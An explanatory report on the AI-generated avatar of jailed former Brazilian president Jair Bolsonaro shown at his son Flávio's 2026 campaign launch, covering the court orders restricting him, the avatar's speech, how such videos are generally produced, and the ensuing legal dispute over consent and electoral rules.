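# The AI avatar of Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil's 2026 presidential campaign

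## Who is Jair Bolsonaro, and why could he not campaign in person?

The AI avatar of Jair Bolsonaro is a computer-generated likeness of Brazil's former president, with a synthetic copy of his voice. It appeared on video at the launch of his son Flávio's presidential campaign on 25 July 2026. Bolsonaro himself was at home in Brasília, serving a 27-year sentence for plotting a coup, under court orders that barred him from communicating with the public. Left-wing parties went to court the day after the launch. The issue was whether a politician who is barred from speaking to voters can have a synthetic stand-in do it for him. *Brazil's Bolsonaro is barred from this year's election* (Brito and Magalhaes, 2026), a Reuters report, notes that most of the worry about AI in elections had been about fakes that spread false information.

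Arguments about the video tend to conflate three questions that need separate answers: whether it fooled anyone, whether it broke election rules, and whether it let Bolsonaro get around the terms of his sentence. All three depend on which restrictions the Brazilian courts had placed on him by July 2026. The courts had imposed several, at different times and on different legal grounds.

### Presidency, defeat and the ban from office

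Bolsonaro, a former army captain, won the presidency in October 2018, weeks after a man stabbed him in the abdomen at a campaign event. He governed from 2019 to 2022. He lost re-election by 49.1% to 50.9% to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of the Workers' Party (PT), who had been president from 2003 to 2010. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, supporters of Bolsonaro stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace.

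Two courts have dealt with Bolsonaro since then. The Supreme Court (STF) rules on the constitution and tries some criminal cases against senior officials. Presidents appoint its eleven justices with the Senate's approval. The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) writes the campaign rules, judges disputes about them and runs the vote.

The electoral court has seven judges, who serve two-year terms and may serve two in a row. Three are sitting Supreme Court justices, and two come from the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for non-constitutional appeals. Each of those courts chooses its members for the electoral court by secret ballot. The president of Brazil appoints the last two judges from a list of lawyers that the Supreme Court draws up. The electoral court's president is always one of the three Supreme Court justices.

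Three Supreme Court justices also sit on the electoral court at any one time, and this overlap has mattered in Bolsonaro's case. Alexandre de Moraes, the justice who oversaw the coup case and now supervises the sentence, was president of the electoral court during the 2022 election. Bolsonaro's supporters regard him as a foe, according to AP's *Brazil's Bolsonaro to serve sentence at home due to ill health*. By the 2026 campaign, the electoral court's president was Kassio Nunes Marques. Bolsonaro had appointed him to the Supreme Court, as Brito and Magalhaes pointed out, so Bolsonaro's opponents also had a reason to distrust a judge.

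The electoral court (TSE) acted first, voting five to two on 30 June 2023 to bar Bolsonaro from standing for office for eight years. The ban counts from the 2022 election, so it runs until October 2030. The court found that he had abused political power and misused official media in July 2022 when, as president and a candidate for re-election, he told a meeting of foreign ambassadors that Brazil's electronic voting system was open to fraud. According to the TSE's report on the case, the suit alleged that the speech had drawn about 589,000 views on his Facebook account and 587,000 on his Instagram account by the time the suit began. YouTube had taken the video down under its policy against false claims of electoral fraud.

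The ban from office kept Bolsonaro off the ballot, but he could still hold rallies, record messages and endorse candidates, and he did all three in the 2024 municipal elections. If the ban had been his only legal problem, he could have joined his son on stage in July 2026.

### The coup conviction

In September 2025 a panel of five Supreme Court justices convicted Bolsonaro, by four votes to one, of trying to stay in power after his defeat. The charges included leading an armed criminal organisation and attempting the violent abolition of the democratic rule of law, AP reported. He has denied wrongdoing.

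In a January 2026 decision, the Supremo Tribunal Federal (2026) gave Bolsonaro's sentence as 27 years and three months, which news reports usually round to 27 years. It consists of 24 years and nine months of *reclusão*, the heavier of Brazil's two forms of imprisonment, and two years and six months of *detenção*. Bolsonaro had to begin the sentence in the closed regime, meaning in a prison cell. The court also imposed a fine worth 248 monthly minimum wages.

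The conviction also meant that Bolsonaro lost his political rights, including the rights to vote and stand for office. Article 15, III of the Brazilian constitution suspends these rights for as long as the effects of a final criminal conviction last, so he could not have run in 2026 even if the electoral court had never banned him. Moraes later relied on the same article when he restricted what could go out in Bolsonaro's name.

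### Why Flávio became the candidate

With Jair Bolsonaro out of the race, many investors and centre-right politicians hoped the right's candidate would be Tarcísio de Freitas, the governor of São Paulo. In December 2025 Flávio Bolsonaro, a senator for Rio de Janeiro and the former president's eldest son, announced that his father had chosen him instead. Jair Bolsonaro made the choice from custody, and their party, the Liberal Party (PL), accepted it.

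The party's decision reflected Bolsonaro's power within it. According to a mid-July political column in Correio Braziliense (2026), a newspaper in the capital, Bolsonaro still controlled the choice of candidates even under house arrest, and PL members who had joined before him were struggling to get their own people onto the ticket for Congress.

Flávio needed voters to remember that he was his father's choice, because his claim to the candidacy rested on it. Some polls in March showed him level with Lula, the sitting president, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Brazilian court grants house arrest for jailed Bolsonaro* (2026), an AFP report. But he also had rivals on the right, including Ronaldo Caiado and Romeu Zema, who, unlike him, had run state governments. According to the same column in Correio Braziliense, politicians watching the race thought Lula would have a harder time winning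 if voters dropped Flávio for Caiado or Zema. His father's support therefore mattered most among conservatives who could vote for one of these rivals instead. Brito and Magalhaes described the campaign's dilemma as how to draw on Jair Bolsonaro's lasting popularity among conservatives when he could not speak in public.

It is hard to know how many votes such an endorsement moves. But the campaign plainly thought it valuable in July 2026, since Flávio had already taken a legal risk to get one.

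### From a cell to house arrest

Bolsonaro had been under restrictions since before his conviction. In mid-2025, while he awaited trial, Moraes barred him from using social media. On 3 August 2025, Bolsonaro joined a rally on Copacabana beach in Rio by telephone, and Flávio posted the material online and then deleted it, according to the BBC News Brasil article *Os argumentos de Alexandre de Moraes para suspender visitas de Flávio* (Carrança, 2026). Moraes responded by placing Bolsonaro under house arrest for the first time, writing that the judiciary "will not allow a defendant to make a fool out of it" (AP translation, in Michigan Public, 2025).

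On 22 November 2025 the police took Bolsonaro into custody after he tried to open his ankle monitor with a soldering iron. He said he had done it out of curiosity. His lawyers suggested it was a side effect of his medication, and Moraes saw signs of an escape plan, according to Correio Braziliense (2026). Bolsonaro began serving his sentence without being released, first at the federal police headquarters in Brasília and from mid-January at the Papuda prison complex.

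Bolsonaro was moved from prison to house arrest because of his health. On 13 March 2026 he went into hospital with pneumonia, which his doctors linked to the lasting effects of the 2018 stabbing. Ten days later the prosecutor-general, Gonet Branco (2026), supported house arrest on humanitarian grounds, arguing that the former president's condition could worsen suddenly and needed round-the-clock monitoring. Moraes granted it the next day for an initial 90 days. On 3 July he kept it in place, as DOL's *Moraes mantém Bolsonaro em prisão domiciliar e exige devolução de armas* (2026) reported.

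Moraes changed where Bolsonaro would serve his sentence but did not make it lighter, according to the ruling as reported in *Decisão de Moraes cerca mais Bolsonaro* (Matos, 2026). Bolsonaro had to stay in the house except for authorised medical trips, and wear an ankle monitor that officers tracked in real time. Visitors had to register, submit to a search and leave their electronic devices at the entrance. Moraes also banned demonstrations within a kilometre of the house. Letícia Moreira, a criminal lawyer whom Matos interviewed, called the result a kind of monitored closed regime. She thought the controls left practically no room for evasion, though that view looked optimistic four months later.

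The rules on communication are the ones that bear on the avatar. IstoÉ, in *Moraes suspende visitas e impõe novas restrições a Bolsonaro* (2026), listed them:

- Bolsonaro could not use a mobile phone, a landline or any other means of contact with the outside.
- He could not use social media, whether directly or through third parties.
- He could not record video or audio.

The issue of third parties had come up in 2025, when Bolsonaro's lawyers asked the Supreme Court what the earlier social media ban covered. The court answered that he could not produce "pre-fabricated material" for other people to publish later. Breaking any of the rules could send him back to prison.

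All of these restrictions applied to things Bolsonaro himself might do, such as making a call, recording a clip or handing something to a visitor, and in March 2026 that probably seemed to be enough.

### The letter of 11 July and the two orders that followed

The first real test came on 11 July 2026, when Flávio went live on social media and read out a letter from his father. In it, Jair Bolsonaro called Flávio his "spokesman", backed his bid for the presidency and asked allies to put aside their quarrels and support him. The letter became known as the "Letter to Brazilians".

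Moraes responded two days later by barring Flávio from visiting his father for 90 days, until 11 October, a week after the first round of voting. He held that Flávio had used his visiting rights to obtain a letter solely to publish it, and he described father and son as repeat offenders, citing the Copacabana call. He also gave Bolsonaro's lawyers 48 hours to explain what their client had known, Carrança reported.

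The lawyers replied that Bolsonaro had not known that Flávio would make the letter public. Moraes did not believe them, because the letter was addressed "to Brazilians" and described Flávio as a candidate and a spokesman, which would be unusual in a private note to a son. The prosecutor-general also thought that Bolsonaro had meant to influence voters, but advised against returning him to a cell, which he considered disproportionate given Bolsonaro's illness.

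On 17 July Moraes took that advice and left Bolsonaro at home on stricter terms. For 30 days only lawyers, doctors and physiotherapists could visit. Moraes banned visits with a political or electoral purpose until the end of the elections, which ruled out one that Bolsonaro's lawyers had requested for Javier Milei, the president of Argentina. He also imposed a new ban on disseminating political-electoral manifestos, "including by third parties, regardless of the medium used", citing the suspension of Bolsonaro's political rights under Article 15, III. Lula's party, the PT, later copied this ban word for word into a petition against the avatar (Partido dos Trabalhadores, 2026).

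This was broader than the March terms, because Moraes had then blocked particular channels (the telephone, social media and recordings), whereas in July he banned a type of content, whoever published it and by whatever means. In the text that the PT reproduced, the ban on political visits has an end date but the ban on manifestos does not, although IstoÉ reported that both would last until the elections were over.

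Nor did Moraes spell out what makes a manifesto Bolsonaro's. With the letter nobody had needed to ask, because he had written it.

### The 2026 election calendar

Brazilian parties choose their candidates at conventions, which in 2026 they could hold between 20 July and 5 August. They then had until 15 August to register the candidates with the electoral courts. The official campaign opened on 16 August. An explicit request for votes before that date counts as early electoral propaganda, which is an offence under election law. On 13 July, Moraes wrote that Flávio's words in presenting the letter might amount to such a request, and he asked the electoral prosecutors to look into it.

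The first round of voting was on 4 October. If no presidential candidate won more than half of the votes, the top two would meet in a runoff on 25 October (B.T., *Bolsonaros søn får forbud mod at besøge sin far i husarrest*, 2026).

The PL held its convention on 25 July, eight days after Moraes banned manifestos and 22 days before the campaign officially began.

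## What was shown at the campaign launch, and how is such an avatar made?

The PL played a 46-second video of the avatar on a big screen during its convention in São Paulo. The avatar's speech is well documented because the party streamed the event and its opponents copied the speech into a court petition. The campaign has disclosed much less about who made the video and how.

### The convention

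The PL met in the Mercado Pago Hall at the Pacaembu stadium (Lago, Matos and colleagues, *Reconciliação com Michelle e presença de Bolsonaro foram os trunfos do PL*, 2026). Flávio arrived after several bad weeks. A Datafolha poll of 2,004 people on 22 and 23 July put him behind Lula, 32% to 40% in the first round and 43% to 48% in a runoff (bne IntelliNews, *Flávio Bolsonaro launches Brazil presidential bid on father's legacy*, 2026). He had no running mate, and several parties that the PL had wanted in its coalition had stayed out. Days earlier, the PL's president, Valdemar Costa Neto, had told reporters that Flávio had not built the base a presidential candidate needs, but that Bolsonaro had chosen him.

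The organisers centred the launch on the Bolsonaro family. Adriano Canutto, who runs a political marketing agency, told Lago and colleagues that the campaign's strongest asset depended entirely on how much of Jair Bolsonaro's political capital it could transfer to his son Flávio. Tarcísio de Freitas, the governor many on the right had wanted as the candidate, joined Flávio on stage and said he knew it hurt that the former president was not with them.

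Several other people took part only by video. Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister of Israel, sent a short endorsement. Flávio's brother Eduardo spoke from the United States. Another brother, Carlos, sent a recording, as did Jair Bolsonaro's wife, Michelle, who said she had stayed at home to look after her husband. Javier Milei came in person and spoke for nearly half an hour. The people who appeared by video spoke for themselves, which Jair Bolsonaro was not allowed to do.

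Accounts disagree about when the avatar appeared. The Brazilian Report's *An AI Bolsonaro tests Brazil's election courts* (2026) puts it at the opening of the convention, and Lago and colleagues place it before an emotional speech by Flávio. The petition that the Partido dos Trabalhadores sent to the Supreme Court the next day puts the speech first. Flávio called his father the victim of a farce and promised that Jair would put the presidential sash on him in January. The presenter then asked Flávio's permission to interrupt, so that his eyes could recover, and told him to watch the big screen for three surprises.

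The PT was a party to the dispute, but its order of events is probably right. The presenter's remark about Flávio's eyes makes little sense unless Flávio had already been crying, and anyone could check the quotation against the online recording. The avatar was apparently the first of the three surprises, and bne IntelliNews reports that Michelle's message came after it.

### What the avatar said

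The avatar opened by saying in Portuguese, "What you are seeing here is not me," and explained that it was a simulation of Bolsonaro's image and voice made with artificial intelligence. Speaking as Bolsonaro, it said everyone there knew he was "imprisoned and silenced" by an unjust and arbitrary decision, over something he had never done. It said no prison would silence the hope that he and his supporters had awakened, or the millions of Brazilians who believed in their country. It then asked the audience to receive "with open arms" the person he had chosen to replace him, "blood of my blood, my son Flávio", and ended with the slogan that Brazil has a future and the future is "Flávio Bolsonaro President".

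The Next Web's *Brazil banned Bolsonaro from speaking. His AI avatar spoke anyway* (2026) credits the 46-second running time to Bloomberg. In the PT's transcript, the disclosure takes up 24 of about 108 words, or roughly ten seconds at an even pace. That leaves more than half a minute of political speech, all in the first person. Immediately after disowning the image, the same voice said "I am imprisoned", and from then on "I" could only mean the real Bolsonaro.

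The published versions of the speech differ in small ways, one of which matters. Lago and colleagues end their transcript at Flávio's name, while the PT and Souza (2026), in *Uso de IA na disputa divide STF e TSE*, include the word "President". That word names the office Flávio was seeking, at a time when nobody could lawfully make an explicit request for votes. Neither transcript contains the verb "to vote". Wright (2026), in *Jair Bolsonaro's AI Clone Is Already Causing Trouble in Brazil's Election*, wrote that the deepfake implored the crowd to vote for Flávio, which is a fair summary of the message but goes further than its wording.

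Flávio's lawyers told the electoral court that the video also carried labels and a watermark, and that the audience knew AI had produced it, according to Mac Cord and Souza (2026), in *Vídeo de IA: Moraes quer explicação*. A written label matters when the video is reposted, because anyone can cut the spoken disclosure from the first ten seconds, while a watermark is harder to remove. The rules also require a campaign to name the technology it used, as Gontijo (2026) noted in *Bolsonaro de IA na convenção do PL reacende debate sobre regras eleitorais*. The spoken disclosure mentioned only "artificial intelligence", not a product or technique.

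Anyone who watched the whole clip is very unlikely to have taken it for a real recording, because it opened with a statement that it was not one, and the people on stage spoke of Jair Bolsonaro as absent. The crowd's response is less clear. Wright described a giant image projected in front of the audience, and Brito and Magalhaes called it a surprise appearance, but neither account mentioned cheers, tears or unease. The reception of Michelle's video is better documented. bne IntelliNews, citing the newspaper Estadão, reported that some Bolsonaro supporters criticised it and were sceptical of it.

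### How far the video travelled

The PL and Flávio each streamed the convention live on their own YouTube channels. The PT told the Supreme Court that both recordings stayed online. Wright linked to a separate copy on YouTube. By 28 July, Moraes was describing the video as widely shared on social media.

None of them gave a view count. The PT, a litigant in the case, wrote of thousands of people in the hall and an "incalculable" number watching the streams. A figure for the streams would have been useful because the electoral court later treated the showing as part of a private event, as AP's *Brazil's electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (2026) reported.

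### Who made it

Flávio's campaign appears to be responsible for the video. Ribeiro (2026) wrote in the magazine Veja, in *A manobra de campanha de Flávio para Bolsonaro 'participar' de convenção*, that Flávio's team had turned to AI so that the former president could show his support. Flávio's lawyers did not dispute this in the electoral court. They described the video as "a technological puppet" but did not say who had built it. His team did not comment on the video to Reuters.

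The campaign has not disclosed which company or staff member produced the video, what software and recordings of Bolsonaro they used, what it cost, who wrote the speech, or who made the final decision to show it. It is also unclear whether Flávio was surprised. The presenter treated him as if he were, but the PT saw a coordinated script, and showing a candidate a legally doubtful video for the first time in front of thousands of people would be a large risk for a campaign.

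The production date is also missing. The team may have checked the video only against the March rules if they made it before Moraes's order of 17 July, but if they started later, they could also have checked it against the broader ban on manifestos.

The idea was about eight months old. After Bolsonaro's arrest in November 2025, PL officials began planning for an election without him, and their proposals ranged from cardboard figures at party events to AI-generated endorsements, according to Folhapress' *Plano do PL para contornar campanha sem Bolsonaro inclui boneco de papelão*. The AI proposal reached Valdemar Costa Neto. Some in the party opposed it because they worried that candidates without Bolsonaro's backing would generate their own endorsements, and that opponents would call even a clearly labelled video deceptive.

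The party's politicians were already using simpler versions. At a vigil in November, Flávio spoke and prayed beside a life-size cardboard figure of his father. Mello Araújo, the deputy mayor of São Paulo, made and posted composite pictures with Bolsonaro. Links to tools that insert the former president into a user's photograph were circulating in WhatsApp groups of supporters and pro-Bolsonaro deputies.

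Juliano Maranhão, a law professor at the University of São Paulo, told Folhapress he thought an AI endorsement would be legal in principle, as long as it carried a label and did not lead voters to believe that Bolsonaro was free. The July script met both conditions in its first three sentences, though there is no evidence that the campaign was following his advice.

### Why the campaign thought it was allowed

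aRede's *Campanha de Flávio descarta punição por IA de Bolsonaro em convenção* (2026), published the day after the convention, reported that the campaign's lawyers had discussed the risks and judged that the video complied with the electoral court's rules and did not breach the restrictions on Jair Bolsonaro. According to the newspaper O Globo, whose report Reuters carried, the main reason was that the campaign had concluded that telling viewers about the AI was a sufficient legal basis for using it. O Globo also reported that nobody had told Jair Bolsonaro in advance that the party would show the video.

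Disclosing that a video is AI-generated is a good answer to the charge that it deceives people, but it less clearly addresses the order of 17 July, because Moraes had banned a type of message in any medium and a label doesn't change the message.

Once the case reached the electoral court, Flávio's lawyers also argued that the video had harmed nobody and was not a deepfake because it had not mixed fabricated footage with real images, The Next Web reported. They denied that it asked for votes, saying the line about receiving Flávio with open arms did not come close to an explicit request. That is a reasonable reading of the line, but the slogan at the end is harder to reconcile with their denial.

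The lawyers compared the avatar to a puppet, calling it a modern version of the paper dolls, posters, masks and shirts that parties have always used to show a leader's support. They reminded the court of the 2018 election, when Lula was in prison and the PT ran Fernando Haddad in his place. Haddad had appeared in a Lula mask, under the slogan "Haddad is Lula". According to Mac Cord and Souza, the lawyers concluded that an endorsement from a party's leader is an ordinary part of political life.

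The PT had already campaigned on the image of a jailed leader in 2018. But a mask only identifies the leader, while the avatar spoke several new sentences in Bolsonaro's voice, including a complaint about the court that had convicted him. The words were probably close to his own views, since he had backed Flávio in his own letter two weeks before. Still, somebody else seems to have chosen them, and viewers could not tell which ones Bolsonaro would have used.

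### Was it a "live avatar"?

A headline on the technology site Digital Trends, over Vivek (2026), *AI turned a disgraced President under house arrest into a live avatar*, suggests something more advanced than what the audience saw. The word "avatar" covers at least three different arrangements:

- A prepared video is a recording that happens to contain synthetic pictures and sound. Its makers write the words, generate the clip and can check all of it before they show it.
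- An operator-driven likeness works like a digital mask. A person talks and moves in front of a camera while software swaps in another face and voice, with a very short delay. The operator can react to the audience.
- A conversational avatar answers by itself. Software turns a spoken question into text, a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) writes a reply, and a synthetic face and voice deliver it. Its makers can give it instructions, but they do not approve each sentence.

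The Bolsonaro avatar was a prepared video. The presenter told people to watch the screen for the surprises. An AFP photo caption in News Central TV's *Bolsonaro Denies Deepfake Campaign Video* (2026) describes an AI-generated video that "is screened" at the launch. Moraes and Flávio's lawyers both treated it as a finished video, and there are no reports of it responding to anyone. Only the broadcast of the convention was live.

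With a fixed script, the campaign's lawyers could read every word beforehand, and the people who wrote and approved the text are responsible for it. A conversational avatar could have said things nobody in the campaign had approved. It would also have conflicted with another of the electoral court's rules, which Gontijo describes as a ban on AI systems that recommend candidates in automated answers.

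### How a prepared avatar is made

Making such an avatar usually takes five stages, though commercial services now combine most of them in one product. The campaign has not described its methods, so the stages below are the standard ones.

The software performs whatever script its user supplies. In GZERO Media's *Too scruffy for Zoom?*, a writer who made an avatar of himself in 2024 with the British video service Synthesia compared it to a digital puppet that opened and closed its mouth to match the words he typed. A 108-word speech like the one in São Paulo takes a minute to type.

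The next stage is voice cloning. The makers collect recordings of the person, preferably without music, echo or crowd noise, and feed them to a model already trained on the speech of many other people. The model represents the voice's distinctive features, such as its pitch, timbre and accent, as a set of numbers. It can then use those numbers to generate speech from a new text that sounds like the person.

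Makers can also start with an actor reading the speech. Software then replaces the actor's voice with the target's while keeping the timing and emphasis. The company Respeecher did this for a film by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which a synthetic Richard Nixon announces that the 1969 Moon landing has failed. Respeecher worked from an actor's reading and from recordings of Nixon's televised appearances, according to Scientific American's *A Nixon Deepfake, a 'Moon Disaster' Speech and an Information Ecosystem*. This method suits political speeches because much of their effect depends on delivery.

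Then the makers need a face and a body. They can take existing footage and change only the mouth and the area around it, which is relatively easy and keeps the person's real gestures, but those gestures belong to a different speech. Or they can generate the whole picture from one or more photographs. Many current systems do this with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture emerges. The photographs keep the face consistent from frame to frame, and the audio guides the movement. If Flávio's lawyers meant their statement about real images literally, the makers generated the whole picture, but the lawyers may have meant only that nobody had spliced the avatar into a genuine recording.

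The avatar's lips have to match each speech sound, closing for "p", "b" and "m" and rounding for "o". People are good at noticing a mismatch, even if they cannot say what bothers them. The jaw, cheeks, eyes and head have to move plausibly too, since a perfect mouth in a still face looks strange. Older tools generated a face first and corrected the mouth afterwards, whereas newer ones tend to produce the face and its speech movements together.

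Editing comes last. The makers generate several versions, keep the best, replace bad moments, adjust the colour and sound, and add a background. They usually add any written label or watermark at this stage. The result is a normal video file that a technician can play on any screen.

None of this requires much material. In 2023, Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, a system that could imitate a voice from a three-second sample, and in 2024 the company showed VASA-1, which could animate a single photograph to match a voice recording. Longer and cleaner recordings still give a better copy, particularly of someone's rhythm and habits of speech. The former president's years of speeches and broadcasts provide a practically unlimited supply, so the makers' main job is to choose suitable recordings.

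The cost is probably modest too. Companies sell voice cloning and talking avatars by subscription, and for a clip of under a minute, a good writer and editor may well cost more than the software. A second message costs even less, because only the script has to change. The PL seems to have had further messages in mind. *Cuidado! Um robô pode decidir o seu voto nas eleições deste ano* (2026), a column in Correio da Manhã, reported that the party was already preparing other occasions to use the avatar if the electoral court's president found it legal.

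How realistic an avatar looks depends on the tools and the care taken in making it. In an Arizona courtroom in 2025, the family of Christopher Pelkey, who was killed in a road-rage shooting, played a video of an avatar they had made of him. It also said early on that it was AI, and PhoneArena's *Family uses AI to present message from loved one* noted small faults in the sound and imperfect lip-syncing. Tools have improved since then. The main descriptions of the Bolsonaro video come from people with a stake in how realistic it is judged to be. The PT told the Supreme Court that the image and voice were identical to Jair Bolsonaro's, while Flávio's side called it a puppet. The electoral court later included the degree of realism in its definition of a deepfake.

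José Jance Marques, a lawyer who researches AI at the University of Brasília, told Souza that nobody could have made the video without Bolsonaro's participation, because cloning platforms make the person being cloned read out phrases and codes in a live check. He named HeyGen and ElevenLabs as the two main services for video and voice clones.

That would be serious for a prisoner who could not use a phone or a computer, and whose lawyers say he authorised nothing. But the argument holds only if the campaign used a service that enforces such a check, and it has not said what it used. Other software runs on the user's computer, with no company to verify anyone. Nixon and Pelkey were dead when other people made their avatars, so neither could have read out a code.

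Marques also said that the platforms keep records of everything their customers generate, and that HeyGen and ElevenLabs had recently signed an agreement to share information with the electoral court. If the campaign used one of them, checking that company's records could settle the matter, because they should show which account ordered the video and what checks it had passed.

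## Did the avatar break the terms of Bolsonaro's house arrest?

Nobody has established that the avatar broke the terms of Bolsonaro's house arrest. Moraes asked Bolsonaro's lawyers whether their client had authorised the video, and they said he had not. Moraes is not known to have ruled on whether he accepted that answer. The case was hard because he had banned political messages "including by third parties", and AI lets a third party make a prisoner appear to speak without asking him.

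### The petition and the 48-hour order

In its petition of 26 July, the Partido dos Trabalhadores (PT) argued that the video fell under the wording of Moraes's order of 17 July. It said that streaming the convention live was dissemination, that the complaint about an unjust decision made the speech political, and that the endorsement and the slogan made it electoral. In the party's view, Moraes had added "including by third parties" to stop other people from getting round the ban for Bolsonaro, and "regardless of the medium used" covered synthetic speech as well as letters. The party called the video worse than the letter because it reached a mass audience and came fewer than ten days after Moraes punished the earlier breach.

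The PT's request was more modest. The party asked Moraes to take note of the breach and send copies of the petition to the prosecutor-general and the electoral prosecutors. It did not ask him to return Bolsonaro to prison, and it never said outright that Bolsonaro had known about the video.

Moraes made Bolsonaro's consent the central issue. On 28 July he gave Bolsonaro's lawyers 48 hours to say whether their client had authorised the use of his image and voice. He also asked prosecutors for their view, Souza reported.

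Moraes also set out the possible consequences of each answer, according to Mac Cord and Souza. If Bolsonaro had agreed to the video's release, that would be a "new and grave" breach days after the last one and could send him back to the closed regime. If he had not agreed, Flávio and the PL would have disrespected the court's order. The video might also count as a deepfake under electoral law, a category Moraes took to include synthetic content that links a person to a candidate without that person's express consent.

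Moraes had asked only whether Bolsonaro authorised the video. Saying yes could send Bolsonaro to prison, while denying it could get his son's campaign into trouble. Bolsonaro could also have known about the video without authorising it, which the question did not cover.

### The lawyers' reply

The lawyers answered on 29 July that Bolsonaro had not authorised the video and could not have done so. He had been allowed almost no visitors since 17 July, and Moraes had already barred Flávio from visiting for 90 days. According to the report that ran beside Souza's article, the lawyers wrote that these restrictions showed there had been no contact "aimed at obtaining specific authorisation". They also said that his sons had openly used his public image in politics since he was president, that he had never objected, and that this reflected the natural trust between a father and his sons.

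The denial is plausible. It fits O Globo's report that nobody had told Bolsonaro about the video in advance, and the campaign had a reason not to involve him, since he had just lost his visitors because of the letter.

Still, the restrictions do not prove the lawyers' claim. They make it unlikely that Bolsonaro approved a video after 17 July, but PL officials had been discussing AI endorsements since November 2025, and Flávio could visit his father until 13 July. After that, Bolsonaro's lawyers and medical staff could still see him, and his wife Michelle, who was looking after him, recorded a message for the same convention. There is no evidence that any of them discussed the avatar with him.

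The phrase "specific authorisation" is also narrow. The lawyers denied that Bolsonaro had approved this particular video, but they described a family in which the sons do not need to ask. They may have added this to help Flávio, since Moraes had said that using the likeness without consent could make the video a deepfake. Claiming a standing permission would have helped Flávio more, but it would have come close to admitting that his father had agreed. The lawyers described years of trust instead, without saying that Bolsonaro had consented.

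### What happened next

Moraes does not seem to have acted on his warning, and his known decisions over the following weeks dealt with the consequences of the letter. On 4 August he gave the prosecutor-general's office five days to respond to Bolsonaro's appeal against the order of 17 July, according to Agência Brasil's *Moraes pede parecer da PGR sobre proibição de visitas a Bolsonaro* (2026). Bolsonaro's lawyers argued in the appeal that a criminal conviction did not entitle the court to restrict his freedom to think and express his ideas.

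A few days later Moraes refused to let Bolsonaro's sons visit for Father's Day. Terra's *Moraes nega pedido de Bolsonaro para receber os filhos* (2026) attributed the ban on visitors to the letter Flávio had read out, not to the avatar.

By 21 August the 30 days without family visits had run out. Moraes allowed two other sons, Carlos and Jair Renan, to see their father but kept Flávio away, according to *Moraes autoriza visitas de Carlos e Jair Renan a Bolsonaro* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil. Moraes again warned that breaking the rules could send Bolsonaro back to the closed regime. On 6 October, two days after the first round of voting, prosecutors told the court they saw no reason to prolong the ban on Flávio's visits. *PGR defende volta de visitas de Flávio a Bolsonaro* (Girotto, 2026) gave the ban's end date as 13 October.

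Moraes's decision on 21 August to let two more of Bolsonaro's sons visit is the best clue to how he saw the matter. He would hardly have allowed this less than four weeks after the convention if he had concluded that Bolsonaro agreed to the video. But that is only an inference about the father. It is not clear whether the prosecutors ever gave an opinion on the avatar, or whether Moraes formally closed the inquiry or simply took no further action. The electoral court later declined to punish the campaign over the deepfake allegation, but that decision did not address the claim that Flávio and the PL had disobeyed the Supreme Court.

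### When do words in a prisoner's likeness count as his own?

The wording of the July order leaves open whether the avatar broke the terms of Bolsonaro's house arrest. In the passage the PT quoted, Moraes banned the "dissemination" of manifestos but did not specify who was barred from disseminating them.

News organisations took Bolsonaro to be the missing subject. Agência Brasil wrote that he could not disseminate manifestos, including through third parties. RedeTV!'s *Moraes dá 48h para Bolsonaro explicar gravação manipulada em evento do PL* (2026) described a ban on his making political statements directly or through intermediaries. On this reading, the order covers other people only when Bolsonaro uses them to get a message out. The PT read it as also covering people who act on their own initiative. The Portuguese, *inclusive por terceiros*, allows that reading, and Moraes seems to have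 shared it, because he wrote that Flávio and the PL would have disrespected the order if Bolsonaro had not agreed.

The PT's reading needs some limit, though. Politicians routinely spread manifestos during a campaign, and Moraes cannot have meant to stop them all. He must have meant manifestos that were in some sense Bolsonaro's, and whether the avatar's speech counts as one depends on what part Bolsonaro had in it.

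If Bolsonaro wrote the avatar's script, that would breach his terms under any interpretation. Moraes had already ruled that Bolsonaro violated them by writing a letter for his son Flávio to read out, according to Estadão Conteúdo's *Moraes mantém Bolsonaro em prisão domiciliar, mas proíbe visitas e manifestos políticos* (2026). Prosecutors had also seen a violation, as Jornal de Brasília's *PGR defende manutenção da prisão domiciliar de Bolsonaro, mas vê violação* (2026) reported. Using a synthetic copy of Bolsonaro's voice instead of Flávio's would make no difference.

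A breach would not automatically have meant prison, since Moraes had kept Bolsonaro under house arrest after the letter. But a second breach within days, and after an express ban, would have been much harder to excuse.

Investigators would need a draft or a witness to prove that Bolsonaro wrote the speech. Visitors had to leave their devices at the entrance, so a script would most likely have left the house on paper or in somebody's memory, and the visitor register would narrow down who could have carried it. The speech's style is weak evidence, because any competent speechwriter could imitate someone with so many speeches on record.

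**If Bolsonaro approved a script that somebody else wrote**, Moraes would probably have treated it the same way, since his warning concerned Bolsonaro's "agreement" to the video's release and did not mention authorship. José Jance Marques, the AI researcher who thought the video needed Bolsonaro's participation, similarly told Souza that people are generally free to make avatars of themselves. But he said that if Bolsonaro used one to take part indirectly in his son's launch, he would be subverting both the electoral court's prohibitions and those of his sentence.

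Approval is harder to prove than authorship, because Bolsonaro could have approved the avatar by nodding to a visitor, which would leave no record. But if a commercial cloning platform had a record of a live consent check, it would show that he had taken part, and probably that he had used a forbidden device to do it.

A general approval given earlier would be harder to judge. If Bolsonaro had told his sons in 2024, when he could still campaign, that they could use his image however they liked, it would be odd to treat that as a breach of an order that Moraes wrote two years later. The same statement in June 2026, a few weeks before the convention, would look much more like approval of the avatar. The lawyers' account of long-standing trust does not rule out either conversation.

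If Bolsonaro knew about the video and said nothing, the two outcomes that Moraes described do not really cover his case. Moraes had banned dissemination, but the passage that the PT quoted did not require Bolsonaro to stop other people or report them.

Under Article 111 of Brazil's Civil Code, silence counts as consent when circumstances or custom justify it and the law does not require an express statement. Bolsonaro's sons used his image for years and he never objected, which might look like such a custom. But Article 111 is a rule for private dealings such as contracts, and using it to send a sick prisoner back to a cell would be a stretch. It is also unclear what Bolsonaro could have done, apart from asking his lawyers to object.

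Here the evidence would have to show what Bolsonaro knew and when, for example through a message to or from someone in the house. The lawyers' reply, as reported, did not address this. It would have been more useful for Moraes to ask when Bolsonaro first heard of the video than whether he had authorised it.

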